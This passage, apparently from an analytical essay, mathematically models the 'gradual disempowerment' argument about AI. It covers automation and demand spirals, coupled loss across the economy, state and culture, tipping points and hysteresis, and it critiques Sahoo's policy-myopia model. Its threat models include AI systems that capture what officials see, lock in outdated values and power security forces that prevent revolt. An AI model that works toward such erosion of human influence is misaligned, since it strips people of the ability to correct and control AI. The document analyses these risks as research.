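change in labour's share = − direct replacement by AI − response to weak demand + new tasks for people

The middle term closes the loop, because companies with disappointing sales automate faster. Chen describes three possible outcomes: new tasks keep up with automation, labour's share settles at a lower level, or labour's share falls to zero. He calls this a stress test, not a forecast. He also suggests the effect on spending could be unusually large, because the top fifth of US earners do about 59% of consumer spending and hold many of the jobs most exposed to AI.

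The proof in Chen's main text doesn't support his condition for a runaway fall, though. In its stability equation, faster replacement and a stronger response to weak demand both push the economy back towards equilibrium, which is the opposite of what he concludes. He also estimates that AI will replace people in only about half of all tasks, but his equation for labour's share doesn't enforce that limit. So the model describes the spiral clearly but isn't yet evidence that one can happen.

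In Fornaro and Wolf's model of a whole economy, workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital save much of their income. In their simulation, AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and lets the economy produce 10% more. But if the central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) where it was, output ends up about 7% lower and workers' consumption about 12% lower. The same arithmetic halved output in the earlier example, where profits rose to 80% of income rather than 43%. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom, and workers eventually consume more than before.

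Automation is an external input to this model, so weak demand doesn't speed it up. Of the three models, only Chen's closes the loop from lost wages to more automation, and it assumes that link.

### The brakes

The critics of the Citrini essay name four main things that could stop a spiral.

Albrecht calls prices the natural brake, since AI makes things cheaper and people then buy more. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, similarly expects lower prices to raise real incomes in the sectors AI doesn't disrupt. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) adds that if unemployment rises a lot, prices will fall even further. Fornaro and Wolf give a reason to doubt that prices will fall quickly. When companies need fewer workers, full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so real wages fall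 through higher prices, which can make the early years of automation inflationary.

Lower interest rates encourage investment and give owners less reason to save. But a central bank may hesitate to cut rates during the early inflation, and later they may already be at zero.

Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) questions the essay's assumption that Washington wouldn't act aggressively as unemployment rose. Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* argues that we would know how to deal with it if AI did crash the economy. Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes, which make workers cheaper to hire and support their incomes.

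**New work.** Albrecht notes that the number of bank tellers rose after cash machines arrived, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. He also argues that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. If AI is 100 times better than people at coding but only 10 times better at care, using AI to replace an hour of human care means giving up ten hours' worth of human coding, so it makes sense to leave care to people. This shows that people would have work, but not what it would pay. In the last row of the wage table, everyone has a job and earns no more than a machine.

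Flight concludes that a lasting slump would require near-total replacement of labour, no fiscal response, hardly any investment to absorb the profits, faster adoption and unlimited growth in computing power. That list seems too strict to me, because Fornaro and Wolf get a slump from a 3-point shift in income if interest rates don't respond. But Flight's conditions do make a lasting spiral look more like a failure of policy than an automatic result of AI, and governments have strong reasons to prevent one while unemployed people can vote.

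The disempowerment argument doesn't need a spiral of layoffs and falling demand, and in one respect such a spiral would count against it. Layoffs hurt companies in these models because companies still depend on human customers, which gives people some influence over them. If machines bought the output instead, there would be no slump and companies could ignore what people want. Flight offers investment as a reason not to worry about lost consumer spending. If investment kept replacing that spending year after year, the result would be close to what Kulveit's group fears, even as GDP kept growing.

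## How strong must the links be?

Even a closed loop can be too weak to matter. *Gradual Disempowerment* claims that misalignment in one system "can aggravate" misalignment in the others. This is true whether a large loss of influence over the economy reduces people's influence over the state by 1% or by half. A 1% reduction would hardly be noticeable, but losing half might be enough to start a runaway decline. A model with three stocks can show how strong the links must be for that to happen.

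### A model with three stocks

Let *x* be the share of human influence that people have lost in a domain, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Each of the three domains gets the same equation:

rate of change of *x*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ + Σⱼ *k*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ − *d*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

The Σ means that the middle term adds up the effects of the other two domains.

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Direct pressure: what AI takes each year, whatever happens in the other domains | Share of influence per year | 0.01 |
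| *k* | Coupling: yearly loss here for each unit of loss in another domain | Per year | 0 to 0.06 |
| *d* | Recovery: the fraction of the existing loss that people win back each year | Per year | 0.10 |

This model is only an illustration. It doesn't come from a published paper, and its values were chosen to make the arithmetic easy. It assumes the couplings are harmful, meaning that a loss in one domain always adds to the loss in another.

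Suppose people have lost half their influence over the economy. With *k* at 0.03, this costs them another 1.5 percentage points of influence over the state each year, and 1.5 over culture. If all three domains have the same numbers and start with no loss, they decline together:

| Coupling *k* | Loss after 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 8.6% | 9.9% | Settles at 10% |
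| 0.03 | 4.5% | 13.8% | 21.6% | Settles at 25% |
| 0.045 | 4.9% | 18.1% | 39.3% | Approaches 100% |
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | No equilibrium; reaches 100% in year 100 |
| 0.06 | 5.3% | 24.6% | 85.9% | No equilibrium; reaches 100% in year 55 |

Without coupling, the loss in each domain stops at 10%, where people win back 1 percentage point a year, as much as AI takes. Coupling adds to that loss in rounds. With *k* at 0.03, a lasting loss of 10 points in one domain eventually adds 3 points in each of the others (0.03 divided by the recovery rate of 0.10, times 10). Each domain has two neighbours that have also lost 10 points, so it loses 6 more. Those 6-point losses then add 3.6 points to each domain, and so on, bringing the total loss in each towards 25 points.

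Each round is 0.6 times as large as the one before, so the loop gain is 0.6. This reinforcing loop makes the loss two and a half times larger, but the loss doesn't grow without limit. At *k* = 0.05 the gain is 1, so every round adds another 10 points and the total never stops growing. At 0.06 the gain is 1.2, and existing losses would grow by 2% a year even if AI stopped adding to them.

People can lose practically all their influence even when the gain is below one, as they do at *k* = 0.045, where the gain is 0.9. In the symmetric case, the long-run loss is *p* / (*d* − 2*k*), which reaches 100% if either the pressure *p* or the coupling *k* is high enough. Without coupling, AI would have to take 10 points a year to cause a total loss, but with *k* at 0.03, 4 points a year would be enough. The domains can therefore harm one another without causing a runaway decline, and people can still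 lose their influence.

Early data would do little to settle the question, because after five years the mildest and worst cases in the table differ by only 1.4 percentage points. None of the indicators discussed earlier could measure influence that precisely.

### A cascade can't run away

Suppose that losing influence over the economy reduces people's influence over the state, but losing influence over the state doesn't affect their influence over the economy. The economy's loss settles at 10%, as it would without the link. With *k* at 0.03, the state's loss settles at 13%, with 10 points from direct pressure and 3 from the economy.

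In a cascade, doubling the coupling to 0.06 would raise the state's loss to only 16%, although the same coupling makes the three-domain loop run away. No coupling strength makes a cascade run away, because the economy's loss and the harm it causes both stop growing. A strong enough cascade could still be disastrous. At *k* = 0.9, the state's loss would settle at 100%.

Some of the loops described earlier may be cascades. For example, if voters are happy with automated passport offices, the return link in the revenue loop is close to zero.

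### Five loops

The domains are unlikely to have equal couplings and recovery rates. In general, the gain of a link is its coupling divided by the recovery rate of the domain it harms. The gains form a three-by-three matrix with zeros on the diagonal, and the losses settle if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below one. This eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which knock-on losses grow or shrink from round to round once they have spread through all the domains.

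With three domains, an equivalent test requires no eigenvalues. The gain of a loop is the product of its link gains, and the losses settle if the gains of all five possible loops add up to less than one.

| Loop | In words | Gain at *k* = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy → state → economy | People with less economic influence lose influence over the state, which then protects their economic role less | 0.09 |
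| Economy → culture → economy | People with less economic influence have less say over culture, which then shapes what they buy and do | 0.09 |
| Culture → state → culture | People with less say over culture lose influence over the state, which then protects their part in culture less | 0.09 |
| Economy → state → culture → economy | Economic losses reach culture through politics, then return | 0.027 |
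| Economy → culture → state → economy | Economic losses reach politics through culture, then return | 0.027 |

The five gains add up to 0.324. This differs from the 0.6 calculated before, but the two measures always reach one at the same point. At *k* = 0.05, for example, the two-way loops contribute 0.25 each and the three-way loops 0.125 each, for a total of exactly one.

The last row corresponds to the spiral in *Memetic Capture*, which runs from culture through politics and economic regulation back to culture. This loop supplies only about a twelfth of the total here, although it sounds the most alarming because it involves every domain. When every link has a gain below one, a longer loop is weaker than a shorter one made of similar links.

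Slow recovery in one domain can make all three run away. Suppose people recover only 2% of their lost cultural influence each year instead of 10%, with *k* still at 0.03 and nothing else changed. The gain of each link into culture rises from 0.3 to 1.5, and the sum of the loop gains rises to 1.26. The economy and the state then run away along with culture, although their own recovery rates haven't changed. This happens whenever the cultural recovery rate is below about 2.6% a year.

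Protecting one domain can also keep losses in the others from running away. At *k* = 0.06, losses in all three domains run away. Suppose a constitution somehow shields people's influence over the state from losses elsewhere. This breaks four of the five loops, leaving only the one between economy and culture, which has a gain of 0.36. The state's loss then settles at 10%, and the losses in the economy and culture each settle at 40%.

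The threshold also depends on how many domains the modeller draws. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses three but says that similar arguments could apply to research or law. With five equally coupled domains, each has four neighbours, so the threshold for *k* falls from 0.05 to 0.025, and a system with couplings of 0.03, which settled with three domains, now runs away. Ecologists find the same effect among species that benefit one another. In *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2011), the strongest average link that such a fully connected system can have and remain stable is roughly inversely proportional to the number of species, whereas with links of random sign it falls only with the square root of that number. A modeller who splits law off from the state should therefore divide the state's old couplings between the two, because copying them to both would create a runaway just by relabelling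 part of the state as a new domain.

Ecologists can estimate the strength of some links in food webs. In *Coupling strength between omnivory loops and their one-species-delete subloops*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) calculated loop strengths in 127 marine food webs from data on diets, consumption and biomass. They found that the ratio of three-link to two-link loop strength was closely related to a web's stability, as were the corresponding ratios for some longer loops. But they had no data on how strongly each species limits its own numbers, the counterpart of *d*, so they set it to zero. This let them compare the webs' resilience, but not determine which webs were stable in the strict sense. For human influence, nobody has comparable estimates even of the couplings.

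### What signs alone can decide

In *Qualitative Economics and the Stability of Equilibrium* (1965), the economists James Quirk and Richard Ruppert asked when the signs of a system's links are enough to show that it returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. Mathematicians call a system sign-stable if it does so whatever the strengths of its links.

Justus (2006), in *Loop analysis and qualitative modeling*, gives their conditions in a simple form. If every variable has some recovery of its own, a system is sign-stable when:

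- no two variables reinforce each other directly, so that if each affects the other, the two links have opposite signs; and
- there are no loops of three or more links.

Predators and prey can meet the first condition, because more prey leads to more predators, which then reduce the prey. The second condition excludes balancing loops as well as reinforcing ones, because a correction that passes through several variables arrives late and, if it is strong enough, overshoots by more each time. *Sign Stability via Root Locus Analysis* (2015) shows that any simple loop of three or more links becomes unstable at some strength.

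The ecologist Robert May applied these conditions to ecosystems in 1973. Like Quirk and his colleagues, he claimed too much for cases where only some variables recover on their own. *When is a matrix sign stable?* (Jeffries, Klee and van den Driessche, 1977) gave a counterexample with five variables in which only the middle one recovers. The middle variable can stay still while the outer pairs swing back and forth forever. The paper also proved a corrected version of the theorem. According to the review *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), Yamada later showed that such exceptions occur only for a vanishingly small set of link strengths.

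The disempowerment diagram fails both conditions even if every domain recovers, because its domains reinforce one another in pairs and in threes. In *Sign properties of Metzler matrices with applications*, Briat (2015) proved that a system like this one, with no negative couplings, is sign-stable only if every variable recovers and there are no loops between variables, as in a cascade.

Two coupled domains settle if the product of their recovery rates is larger than the product of their couplings. We can tell from the signs in a causal loop diagram that both products are positive, but not which is larger.

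A system that fails the test can still settle. Briat also proved that if every variable recovers, the system always settles when the couplings are weak enough. A diagram of mutual reinforcement with recovery in every domain is therefore compatible with both settling and running away.

If even one variable has no recovery, the signs of the links are enough to show that a system of this kind can't be stable, whatever the strength of the couplings. If people could never regain any influence over culture, for example, constant pressure would keep increasing their loss there, and the couplings would spread it to the economy and the state. A proponent of the argument would then not need estimates of *k*, but would have to show that recovery in some domain is zero, which is a much stronger claim than that it is getting weaker.

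The signs of the links also determine the direction of some effects. If every coupling is harmful and the system settles, Briat's results imply that more pressure on one domain never reduces the loss in any other. At *k* = 0.03, doubling the direct pressure on the economy alone raises the loss there from 25% to 38%, and the losses in culture and the state from 25% to 31%. If economic losses instead made voters organise and regain influence over the state, that coupling would be negative and this would no longer be guaranteed.

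The biologist Richard Levins developed loop analysis for such mixed cases. It groups loops, and sets of loops that share no variables, into levels by the total number of variables they involve. Justus explains that a system is stable if feedback is negative at every level and the lower levels are strong enough relative to the higher ones. In the three-domain model, the third level compares the product of the three recovery rates with the total feedback through the couplings. Dividing both by that product gives the five-loop test.

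Loop analysis shows which comparison matters, but making that comparison usually requires numbers. Justus also stresses that loop analysis strictly describes only tiny disturbances around an equilibrium. This isn't a problem in the three-domain model, because its links have the same strength at every level of loss, but few would expect a society to behave so regularly. An estimate of *k* that is accurate for today's small losses might therefore be wrong for large ones.

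### Delays

The effect of a delay depends greatly on which link it is in. The table compares the model without delays to versions in which either the couplings or all of the recovery respond to losses as they stood ten years earlier.

| Delayed link | *k* | Without the delay | With a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | 0.03 | 13.8% after 20 years; settles at 25% | 10.2% after 20 years; settles at 25% |
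| Coupling | 0.06 | Runs away, eventually growing by 2% a year | Runs away, eventually growing by 0.9% a year |
| Recovery | 0 | Rises steadily to 10% | Peaks at 15% in year 20, then settles at 10% |
| Recovery | 0.03 | Rises steadily to 25% | Peaks at about 41% around year 33, then settles at 25% |

Delays in the couplings change only how fast the system settles or runs away. *Sub-homogeneous positive monotone systems are insensitive to heterogeneous time-varying delays* (2014) proves that a linear system with no negative couplings settles with bounded delays if and only if it settles without them. If lost wages took a decade to affect politics, people would have more time to act, but the threshold for *k* would still be 0.05. The delay could also mislead them, because a loop that will eventually run away would look harmless for longer.

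Delayed recovery causes overshoot. With a ten-year delay, people respond to the loss as it was ten years ago, so they do too little while it is growing and too much once it is shrinking. In a single domain, the outcome depends on the recovery rate multiplied by the delay, as *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) sets out. If this product is above about 0.37, the loss swings around its equilibrium before settling, and if it is above about 1.57, the swings grow. At a recovery rate of 0.10 per year, these thresholds are delays of 3.7 and 15.7 years.

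Coupling makes slow recovery more dangerous. At *k* = 0.03, the longest delay that still allows the system to settle falls from 15.7 years to 11.6. Of the checks described earlier, strikes and protests work much faster than that, and most laws probably do too, but cultural antibodies might not.

A single fixed delay also makes the modelled loop less stable than the real one, because some checks work within weeks and others take decades. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) supports the view that a balancing loop is more stable when its delays vary than when every response arrives after the average delay.

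Even a temporary peak could do lasting damage. In this model, people win back a tenth of their lost influence each year, whether they have lost 4% or 41%. If large losses weakened their ability to recover, the loss might never fall back to 25%.

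## When would the loss be irreversible?

In the three-domain model, people win back a tenth of their lost influence every year, however little they have left. As long as the loop gain is below one, influence therefore returns to its old level whenever AI pressure does. *Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a much stronger conclusion, that the loss could be "effectively irreversible". This could mean at least three things:

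- Recovery is impossible. Influence doesn't return however far the pressure falls.
- Recovery needs the pressure to fall below its old level. This is called hysteresis, and it means that the way back is harder than the way down.
- Recovery is slow. Influence returns once the pressure is back at its old level, but this takes decades or centuries.

A loss counts as irreversible here if it remains after the pressure has returned to its old level. This happens only when recovery is impossible or there is hysteresis.

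The three can look the same from the outside for a long time. When fertiliser washes into a lake, its phosphorus feeds algae and the water turns green. Carpenter's *Eutrophication of aquatic ecosystems* reports that some lakes recovered after phosphorus inputs fell, while others stayed green because their sediments kept releasing phosphorus from earlier years. Soil on the surrounding farms can leak phosphorus for even longer, and University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* suggests that recovery could take a thousand years. Someone who watched such a lake for 20 years couldn't tell whether it was recovering slowly or would never recover.

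### What the text claims

*Gradual Disempowerment* mostly suggests that recovery would be impossible. It describes the disempowerment as "global and permanent" in the executive summary and warns in the conclusion that people could end up unable to recover at all. The word "effectively" in the abstract allows for hysteresis, where recovery is possible in principle but not in practice. The paper never suggests that the loss would merely be slow to reverse.

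*Gradual Disempowerment* describes the loss as irreversible in stronger terms than its mechanisms support. It gives several ways in which losing influence makes further losses harder to resist, and these could produce hysteresis, but it doesn't say at what point recovery would fail. It lists identifying the key thresholds or tipping points as a research priority, and it concludes that people can still intervene now.

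The loss could also be permanent because the competition that the paper describes keeps the pressure high forever, even in a society that would recover quickly if the pressure eased. "Permanent" would then be a forecast about AI adoption, whereas "irreversible" is a claim about how society would respond if adoption went into reverse. The difference would matter a great deal to a government that found a way to reduce the pressure after 50 years, because it determines whether society would recover.

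### One diagram, two models

Let *h* be human influence, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as people could have). AI erodes a fraction *e* of the existing influence each year, and people rebuild some of what they have lost. The diagram has three loops:

- Influence → (+) rebuilding → (+) influence. This loop is reinforcing, since people use the influence they have to get more.
- Influence → (−) lost influence left to rebuild → (+) rebuilding → (+) influence. This loop is balancing.
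- Influence → (+) erosion → (−) influence. This loop is balancing too, because a fixed fraction of a smaller amount is a smaller loss.

Both of the following equations match the signs of the links in this diagram. The rebuilding rate *r* is 0.4 per year, and d*h*/d*t* is the yearly change in influence.

Model A: d*h*/d*t* = *r* *h*(1 − *h*) − *e* *h*

Model B: d*h*/d*t* = *r* *h*²(1 − *h*) − *e* *h*

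The two equations differ only in the exponent 2. In Model A, people rebuild influence separately, as when a worker wins a lawsuit on her own, while in Model B they have to act together. If 800 people in a town have influence, they can form about 320,000 pairs, but 400 people can form only about 80,000. Leaving aside the 1 − *h* term, halving the number of people with influence therefore halves the rebuilding in Model A and cuts it to a quarter in Model B.

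Influence stops changing when rebuilding equals erosion. Dividing both by *h* gives 0.4(1 − *h*) = *e* for Model A and 0.4*h*(1 − *h*) = *e* for Model B.

At *e* = 0.064, Model A has a nonzero equilibrium where 1 − *h* = 0.16, so influence settles at 0.84. Model B has nonzero equilibria where *h*(1 − *h*) = 0.16, at 0.80 and 0.20. Between these two values, rebuilding is larger than erosion and influence climbs to 0.80. Below 0.20, erosion is larger and influence falls to zero. Model B is therefore bistable at this pressure, with stable states at 0.80 and zero and a threshold between them at 0.20. Zero is also an equilibrium in Model A, but an unstable one, because any influence people still have will grow.

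Now suppose *e* rises to 0.12. In Model A, erosion and rebuilding balance when 1 − *h* is 0.30, so influence settles at 0.70. In Model B, they would balance only if *h*(1 − *h*) were 0.30, but this product peaks at 0.25, when *h* = 0.5. Erosion therefore exceeds rebuilding at every level of influence, and influence collapses.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.064 | Settles at 0.84 | Settles at 0.80 if it starts above 0.20 |
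| *e* raised to 0.12 | Falls to 0.70 | Falls towards zero |
| *e* back at 0.064 | Returns to 0.84 | Keeps falling if *h* is already at 0.10 |
| Recovery from 0.10 needs *e* below | 0.36 | 0.036 |

The last row uses *h* = 0.10 in the same conditions, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.036. Pressure of 0.12 would never push influence in Model A down to 0.10, but if something else did, influence would recover to 0.83 within about 19 years of *e* returning to 0.064.

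In Model B, at *e* = 0.12, influence takes about 46 years to fall from 0.80 to 0.20, and another ten to reach 0.10. If people restore the old pressure within the first 46 years, influence recovers. After 56 years, they would have to reduce *e* below 0.036. Holding it at 0.03 would bring influence back to 0.20 in about 46 years, and only then could the pressure return to 0.064 without causing another collapse.

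If the pressure instead rises very slowly, influence in Model B declines smoothly from 0.80 to 0.50, and the collapse begins when *e* passes 0.10. People would still have half of their influence at that point, which fits the claim in *Disempowerment spirals* that the point of no return comes well before the end.

How much people lose doesn't determine whether they can get it back. At *e* = 0.38, influence in Model A settles at 0.05, a nearly total loss, but it returns to 0.84 if the pressure goes back to 0.064.

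Model B has hysteresis, but recovery is never impossible while people have any influence left. If *e* fell to zero, they could rebuild their influence from 0.01 to 0.20, though it would take about 245 years. *Network switches and their role in circadian clocks* describes biological switches with feedback so strong that they stay on after the stimulus has dropped to zero. Model B would behave like this if there were a limit to how far people could reduce the pressure. For example, if they couldn't get *e* below 0.03 because nobody can uninvent AI, the threshold at that pressure would be about 0.08, and a society with less influence than that could never recover.

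### Thomas's rule

A causal loop diagram can show whether a system meets a necessary condition for bistability. René Thomas conjectured in 1981 that a system can have several equilibria only if it contains a reinforcing loop, according to *Differential and graphical approaches to multistability theory for chemical reaction networks* (2007). Others proved special cases, and *Graphic requirements for multistationarity* (Soulé, 2003) gave a general proof for differential equations.

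If influence is the only variable, we can plot how fast it changes at each level. The equilibria are the points where this curve crosses zero. A curve that only falls can cross zero only once, so a second equilibrium requires the curve to rise somewhere. Where it rises, extra influence makes influence grow faster (or shrink more slowly), which is a reinforcing loop.

For several variables, Soulé used a test that David Gale and Hukukane Nikaido had developed for economics. The rule requires each equilibrium to be a proper crossing and the variables to have no hard lower or upper limit. Soulé gives an example where two variables can't go below zero and two equilibria exist without a reinforcing loop. Human influence can't go below zero either, so a modeller who finds an equilibrium at exactly zero should check whether the rule applies. It applies to Models A and B because their equations also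 make sense for negative numbers.

Thomas's rule is most useful for ruling out bistability. If AI drives every loss directly and the domains don't affect themselves or one another, there is no reinforcing loop, so the system can't have two equilibria. Someone who thinks a common driver explains the whole decline therefore can't also appeal to a tipping point of this kind.

We learn much less when a model passes the test. *Graphical Requirements for Multistationarity in Reaction Networks and their Verification in BioModels* (2018) notes that a network of chemical reactions passes if any of its reactions is reversible or involves two molecules. A diagram of gradual disempowerment passes almost as easily. Model A also passes, because the rule counts unstable equilibria and Model A has one at zero. The three-domain model has many reinforcing loops, but at a coupling of 0.03 it has only one equilibrium,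 and losses settle at 25% wherever they start.

### What the argument has to add

The system is bistable only if the loop has enough gain and rebuilding falls faster than influence itself as influence gets low. A causal loop diagram doesn't show whether either condition holds.

A high loop gain doesn't by itself make the loss irreversible. At *e* = 0.064, the gain of the rebuilding loop in Model A is 6.25 when influence is close to zero (0.4 divided by 0.064), so the loop amplifies the little influence people have left and they recover. In Model B, the gain is 1.75 at the threshold but close to zero when influence is close to zero, so a small amount of remaining influence dies out.

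Biologists have found the same requirement in cells. *Ultrasensitive response motifs* explains that a reinforcing loop produces bistability only if at least one of its links responds more than proportionally. Otherwise, the system has a single stable state. In *The smallest chemical reaction system with bistability*, Wilhelm (2009) looked for the simplest set of reactions with two stable states and found one with four. Two form the reinforcing loop, one filters out small stimuli so that "off" is stable, and one keeps the system from growing without limit. In Model B, the need to act together is the filter, and the 1 − *h* term limits growth.

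Model A and Model B are both special cases of a published model of how behaviour spreads. In *Simplicial models of social contagion*, Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2018) assumed that a person can pick up a new norm from one acquaintance or from two at once in a group of three, and that people abandon the norm at a constant rate. Their averaged equation is Model A when persuasion is only one-to-one and Model B when it happens only in groups. They also ran simulations on records of face-to-face contact in a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a high school. When group persuasion was strong enough, whether the norm persisted or died out could depend on how many people had adopted it at the start.

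Most real rebuilding would be a mixture. Suppose people do a little of it alone, at a rate of 0.07, and the rest in pairs, at 0.33:

d*h*/d*t* = (0.07 + 0.33*h*) *h*(1 − *h*) − *e* *h*

At *e* = 0.064, influence settles at 0.81, and at 0.12 it falls to 0.45 without collapsing. When *e* returns to 0.064, influence recovers from any level above zero, because what people rebuild alone is enough to outpace erosion. Recovery from a very low level would be slow. At 0.01, influence would initially grow by less than 1% a year. Moving less than a fifth of the rebuilding from pairs to individuals therefore makes an irreversible loss reversible. Anyone who claims the loss is irreversible has to show that people can achieve very little on their own.

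Research on group behaviour gives some support to Model B. The review *Contagion dynamics on higher-order networks* (2024) finds that a behaviour that spreads only through groups is very hard to start with only a few people. *Multi-group SIS Epidemics with Simplicial and Higher-Order Interactions* (2020) compares models of this kind of spread to those of the sociologist Mark Granovetter, in which people adopt something only after a certain fraction of their contacts have.

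But models in which everyone mixes equally, as in Model B, can be misleading. *Group dynamics shape contagion onsets and multistable active phases under collective reinforcement* (2026) finds that, with group sizes and turnover measured in real social systems, abrupt transitions required extremely strong group reinforcement. It also finds that when groups are all of similar size, more frequent movement between them can make bistability more likely, so assuming equal mixing needn't always bias the results in the same direction.

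### Coordination, protest and skills

Three passages in *Gradual Disempowerment* could support modeling a rebuilding flow that falls faster than influence. All three describe people becoming less able to resist or recover, but none specifies how steeply that ability declines.

The passage on coordination comes closest to Model B, where people can rebuild influence only by acting together, if AI-shaped culture makes it harder for people to organise. But Model B requires coordination to depend on how many people still have influence, and coordination might instead get harder because AI improves. In that case, a modeller should lower *r* as the pressure rises and raise it again as the pressure falls. If *r* in Model A drops to 0.2 while *e* rises to 0.12, influence falls to 0.40, but it returns to 0.84 when both go back to their old values.

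Model B's filter could represent a state that uses AI to foresee and prevent small protests but can't stop large ones. For example, if the police could disperse any crowd of fewer than 10,000, only a larger movement could win back influence. The paper instead describes a hypothetical state that can stop any challenge, which calls for a different model.

The skills passage, on people and firms no longer investing in abilities that AI may replace, fits Model A better. If each translator can train one apprentice a year, half as many translators can train half as many apprentices. Rebuilding would fall more than proportionally only if skills depended on one another, as when a hospital without anaesthetists can't operate and so can't train new surgeons. The passage doesn't mention such dependence. By itself, it mainly suggests that recovery would be slow, since people take years to learn a profession.

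### Telling the models apart

The best evidence would come from people who lost different amounts of influence and then saw the pressure ease. With *e* at 0.064, influence would change at these yearly rates:

| Influence left | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +5.6% | +2.0% |
| 0.50 | +13.6% | +3.6% |
| 0.30 | +21.6% | +2.0% |
| 0.10 | +29.6% | −2.8% |

In Model A, those who have lost the most recover fastest in percentage terms, while in Model B they keep losing. After an employer withdraws an AI system, researchers could look for this difference by following union branches that had lost 30%, 70% and 90% of their say over working conditions. They would need to adjust for the branches' earlier strength, since the ones that lost most may have been weak for other reasons. They would also have to keep counting branches that dissolved, because otherwise the surviving weak branches would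 look like evidence for Model A.

Another test needs only one society, observed over time. In Model B, recovery from small setbacks becomes much slower as the tipping point approaches. At *e* = 0.064, people recover half of a small loss in 3.6 years, but at 0.099 they need more than 30. In Model A, the same increase in pressure lengthens the time only from 2.1 to 2.3 years. A slowdown wouldn't prove Model B, since slower courts or legislatures could also cause one. But if AI pressure rose a lot and people still recovered as quickly as before, that would be evidence against a nearby tipping point.

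### Lock-in by security forces

*Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a state whose AI-powered police and military can prevent any meaningful protest or revolution. A modeller should represent this by setting *r* to zero, which turns Models A and B into the same equation:

d*h*/d*t* = − *e* *h*

Influence now halves about every 11 years at *e* = 0.064. If the pressure falls to zero, influence stays at its current level. No reduction in pressure can restore any lost influence, so this is the argument's clearest case of irreversible loss, and it requires no reinforcing loop or threshold. At zero pressure every level of influence is an equilibrium, but this doesn't contradict Thomas's rule, because the rule doesn't apply to a continuous range of equilibria.

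The lock-in claim needs its own evidence. AI security forces could stop a revolution without stopping people from voting, suing or going on strike, so *r* falls to zero only if those routes have already failed or the state is willing to use force against people who use them. The paper calls revolution a last resort, and governments may tolerate the milder routes partly because they fear it. If so, removing the threat of revolution could weaken all the other routes. If courts and elections kept working anyway, *r* would fall but stay above zero, and the outcome would again depend on whether people could rebuild influence alone.

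A lock-in might not show up in advance in measurements of human influence, because *r* could drop to zero while *h* was still 0.80. It would make more sense to track how much military and police work machines can do, and whether the remaining soldiers and police could still refuse an order. Keeping enough people in the security forces might prevent a lock-in, but slowing AI adoption in offices and schools wouldn't. Recovery from a lock-in would depend on something that restored *r*, such as the security system breaking down or another country intervening.

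## What does a published model of the argument show?

Few researchers have published equations for gradual disempowerment itself. The most ambitious attempt is a workshop paper from March 2026, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026). Sahoo claims to formalise the process and to show by simulation that it operates across economic, political and cultural systems at once. The paper builds on the work of Kulveit's group and describes a scenario around 2049 in which governments let AGI allocate their resources.

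### Three mechanisms in words

Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow, hidden risks. Sahoo argues that it would be the main cause of disempowerment after AGI, through three mechanisms:

1. **Salience capture.** AI systems choose what officials and the public see, and they favour whatever holds attention. A government may know that preventing an economic collapse matters more than managing a visible jobs crisis, and still spend its money on the jobs crisis.
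2. **Capacity cascade.** Each crisis uses up emergency funds and pulls analysts away from long-term work, and forecasters who are constantly interrupted leave. Eventually the institution can't judge what its AI recommends. Below some threshold, it won't pay to rebuild that ability, because the AI already does the job.
3. **Value lock-in.** AI systems keep pursuing the values people gave them in, say, 2026. By 2050 people want other things, but the institutions that could have revised the AI's goals have withered.

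Salience capture drives the loss of capacity, which allows value lock-in. Value lock-in then leaves institutions less able to resist salience capture. Sahoo also adds links between domains. For example, people with less economic power fund fewer independent newspapers and universities, which leaves fewer people able to scrutinise the government.

### One stock in the equations

The appendix has one equation for how things change from year to year:

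*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − *δD* − *α* if unused)

*C* is human decision-making capacity, meaning an institution's ability to challenge and change what AI recommends. *D* is delegation, the share of decisions made without human deliberation. Sahoo sets the erosion rate *δ* at 0.08 per year and the extra loss from disuse, *α*, at 0.09. If capacity is 0.80 and the institution delegates half its decisions, capacity falls to 0.768 the next year, or to 0.696 if that capacity also goes unused.

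A second equation makes delegation rise when salience rises or capacity falls, but Sahoo never gives its exact form. The two equations form a reinforcing loop with two minus links, in which less capacity leads to more delegation, which reduces capacity further.

The equations leave out most of the verbal argument. They treat salience as an outside input, which Sahoo lists as a limitation, and have no variable for value lock-in. One chart shows locked-in values causing a 68% "welfare divergence" by 2050 and public forums on values reducing it to 25%, but neither number can come from the published equations.

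The model also has only one stock, so it can't represent the economy, culture and the state affecting one another, or show that they amplify one another's losses. A model of the coupling Sahoo describes would need at least three capacities and a strength for each link between them.

### Where the timings come from

Sahoo's main result is how long capacity takes to fall below the threshold. The paper doesn't give the threshold a value, but 0.25, a loss of three quarters, reproduces the results well. The table assumes that capacity starts at 1 and that institutions delegate every decision from the first year.

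| Case | *δ* | *α* | Sahoo's result | Decay to 0.25, no disuse | Decay to 0.25, disuse every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.03 | 0.02 | 40–50 years | 45.5 years | 27.0 years |
| Baseline | 0.08 | 0.09 | 15–20 years | 16.6 years | 7.4 years |
| Fast | 0.15 | 0.15 | 8–12 years | 8.5 years | 3.9 years |

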